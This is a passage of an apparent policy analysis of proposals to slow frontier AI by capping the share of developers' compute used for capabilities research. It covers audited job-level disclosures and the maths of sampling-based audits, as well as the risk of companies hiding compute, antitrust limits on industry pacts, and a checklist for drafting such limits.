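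In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggested setting minimum shares for some uses of a developer's compute. A developer might have to use at least 70% to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety work whose code and results it publishes, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Auditors would only have to check that the company had published the safety work, not judge whether it was really about safety. If a company disguised work on improving its models' abilities as safety work, it would have to share those improvements with its rivals.

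By November the project preferred a direct cap on capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI models more able. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would first require audited disclosures. Dean and Larsen (2026) describe the process in more detail on the proposal's own website:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the type of chip, the hours used and the person or account responsible.
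2. It converts the hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalent hours.
3. AI systems and human reviewers sort the jobs. Any job that improves models' abilities counts as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety.
4. The company publishes the share for each category, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from outside the capabilities category.
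5. An independent auditor checks the disclosure.

The random sample is a fairly strong check on large errors. The company would draw projects at random, with each project's chance of selection proportional to its compute. If 10% of the supposedly harmless compute were really capabilities work, 30 draws would have a 96% chance of including some of it (1 − 0.9³⁰). If only 2% were, the chance would fall to 45%. Both figures assume that readers would recognize capabilities work from the company's own description.

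In their example, capabilities research takes 64% of a company's compute before the cap. That is plausible, since Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use, a somewhat wider category than capabilities research.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year. They use the term for very fast progress once AI systems do much of the work of improving AI. They think a year is "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover, and would use that time to put a more durable system in place. Nobody has tried such a cap, and they write that they are not very confident in any single detail.

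A cap on the share of compute used for research would cost developers less than a cap on acquiring compute. Anthropic told investors that customers wanted more computing than it could supply, and it earned $2.08 in revenue for each dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026. Developers could therefore earn money from compute they moved from research to customers, although prices would fall if they all did so at once.

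Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are unsure that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the harms, partly because the government might regulate badly. They would begin with transparency and move resources away from the riskiest research only if AI research passed a danger threshold.

Another worry is that China would catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American work closely. It concludes that limits on compute or on automated research would use up part of the American lead but probably not all of it, partly because Chinese developers would have less new American work to learn from. The same argument applies to an acquisition cap, though a deep enough cut under either kind of limit could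 erase the lead.

### Why limits on use also need a full count

If a developer hides some of its compute, a cap set as a share of its total will be calculated incorrectly. Under a 15% cap, Larch could use 26,250 of its 175,000 H100-equivalents for capabilities research. If it left the rival's lease of 20,000 out of its disclosure, an auditor would count 155,000 and allow 23,250. Larch could then use the hidden 20,000 for research as well, for a total of 43,250, which is 65% more than the cap allows.

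Logging cannot solve this, because a company's log records only the machines connected to it. Lifland therefore argues that auditors must verify both that the compute they can see does what the company reports and that the company has no other compute. Lifland thinks nearly every proposal for slowing AI needs both checks, even rules on safeguards, because a company could ignore the safeguards on machines that nobody inspects. An auditor could establish the company's total compute from the reports that an acquisition cap requires from suppliers, chip sellers and owners.

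Dean and Larsen also think their basic method is not robust enough if companies have a strong reason to cheat. Two of the problems that worry them most, external compute and misclassified research, could arise without anyone deliberately lying. They think extra auditing could keep the error at about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a developer that reported 15% could be using 21%.

A limit set as a share of the fleet also grows with the fleet, so if Larch doubled its compute, its research allowance would double too. Cutting the share from 64% to 15% reduces research compute by a factor of about 4.3. If the fleet doubled every nine months, as the leading single systems have done, Larch's research compute would return to its old level in about 19 months.

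A fixed ceiling on research compute would prevent this. The 2026 proposal *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary* recommends one, and argues that taxes on AI output, bans on new data centers and six-month pauses in training would each have serious drawbacks. A drafter could combine the ceiling with a looser cap on total acquisition, which would still limit how much research a company could do even if auditors misclassified half of its work.

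Disclosures also need a legal penalty for false statements. Dean and Larsen would first use the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires of frontier developers, then financial filings or a dedicated law. Companies already face liability for false statements in a prospectus, but only if they sell shares to the public.

### Agreements between developers

Developers could adopt either kind of limit by agreement, without a new law. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for leading AI companies to coordinate on slowing frontier AI development, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX joined him that day, according to Holland & Knight. Amodei suggested that the companies might limit training compute or the use of AI to improve AI, and acknowledged that coordination could need government mediation or an antitrust waiver.

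The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal regardless of their benefits, including those whose only purpose is to restrict output. If an agreement is part of a legitimate joint project, courts weigh its benefits against the harm to competition. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a pact to slow AI development as a restriction on output, and that the safety motive would probably not make the pact legal under the stricter test.

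A pact to buy less compute looks especially vulnerable to an antitrust challenge, because compute determines how many customers a developer can serve. A pact to limit the share used for capabilities research might be easier to defend, since it could increase service to customers, but it would still slow innovation. The risk is greater because Google, Microsoft and xAI would be agreeing to limit purchases that Anthropic makes partly from them. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that its ties to the large cloud companies have already attracted antitrust scrutiny.

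Holland & Knight sees less risk in companies jointly funding safety research while each sets its own development schedule. Existing law only partly protects joint research, so the firm thinks government involvement, and perhaps a new exemption, is important. A company can also act without waiting for rivals, as Anthropic did when it committed to giving outside evaluators continuing access to its systems. A developer could likewise publish audited compute disclosures.

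A statute that sets the number avoids most of this problem, because developers would be obeying a law rather than bargaining with one another. If Congress prefers a voluntary agreement, it should first pass the exemption and specify which limits the exemption covers.

### A checklist for judging a draft limit

1. Does the limit cover every supplier and every kind of deal? American quotas on H200 sales left Chinese companies free to rent faster Blackwell chips abroad.
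2. Does someone keep one total for each developer? The remote access rule adds up compute by data center, not by customer.
3. Do small orders count toward that total? Under the AI Diffusion Rule, small orders did not use up any of a country's limit.
4. Does the definition of a buyer follow control and benefit? BIS's suspended Affiliates Rule looks only at ownership.
5. Does the measuring period have no reset date? The Diffusion Rule's small-order allowance renewed each January.
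6. Does the limit apply when capacity grows or changes hands after delivery? Controls on shipments did not clearly stop an operator abroad from giving chips it already had to a Chinese tenant.
7. Can the regulator check the developer's figures against someone else's? Under the Diffusion Rule only the customer knew its yearly total.
8. Does every exception have a ceiling? The remote access rule exempts recommendation systems of any size.
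9. Does the text still work if the regulator does nothing? The Diffusion Rule had no figures for the years after 2027, and its promised replacement took 18 months.
10. Does the regulator clearly have power over rented computing? BIS used a law about goods to limit a service, and lawyers still dispute how far that power reaches.
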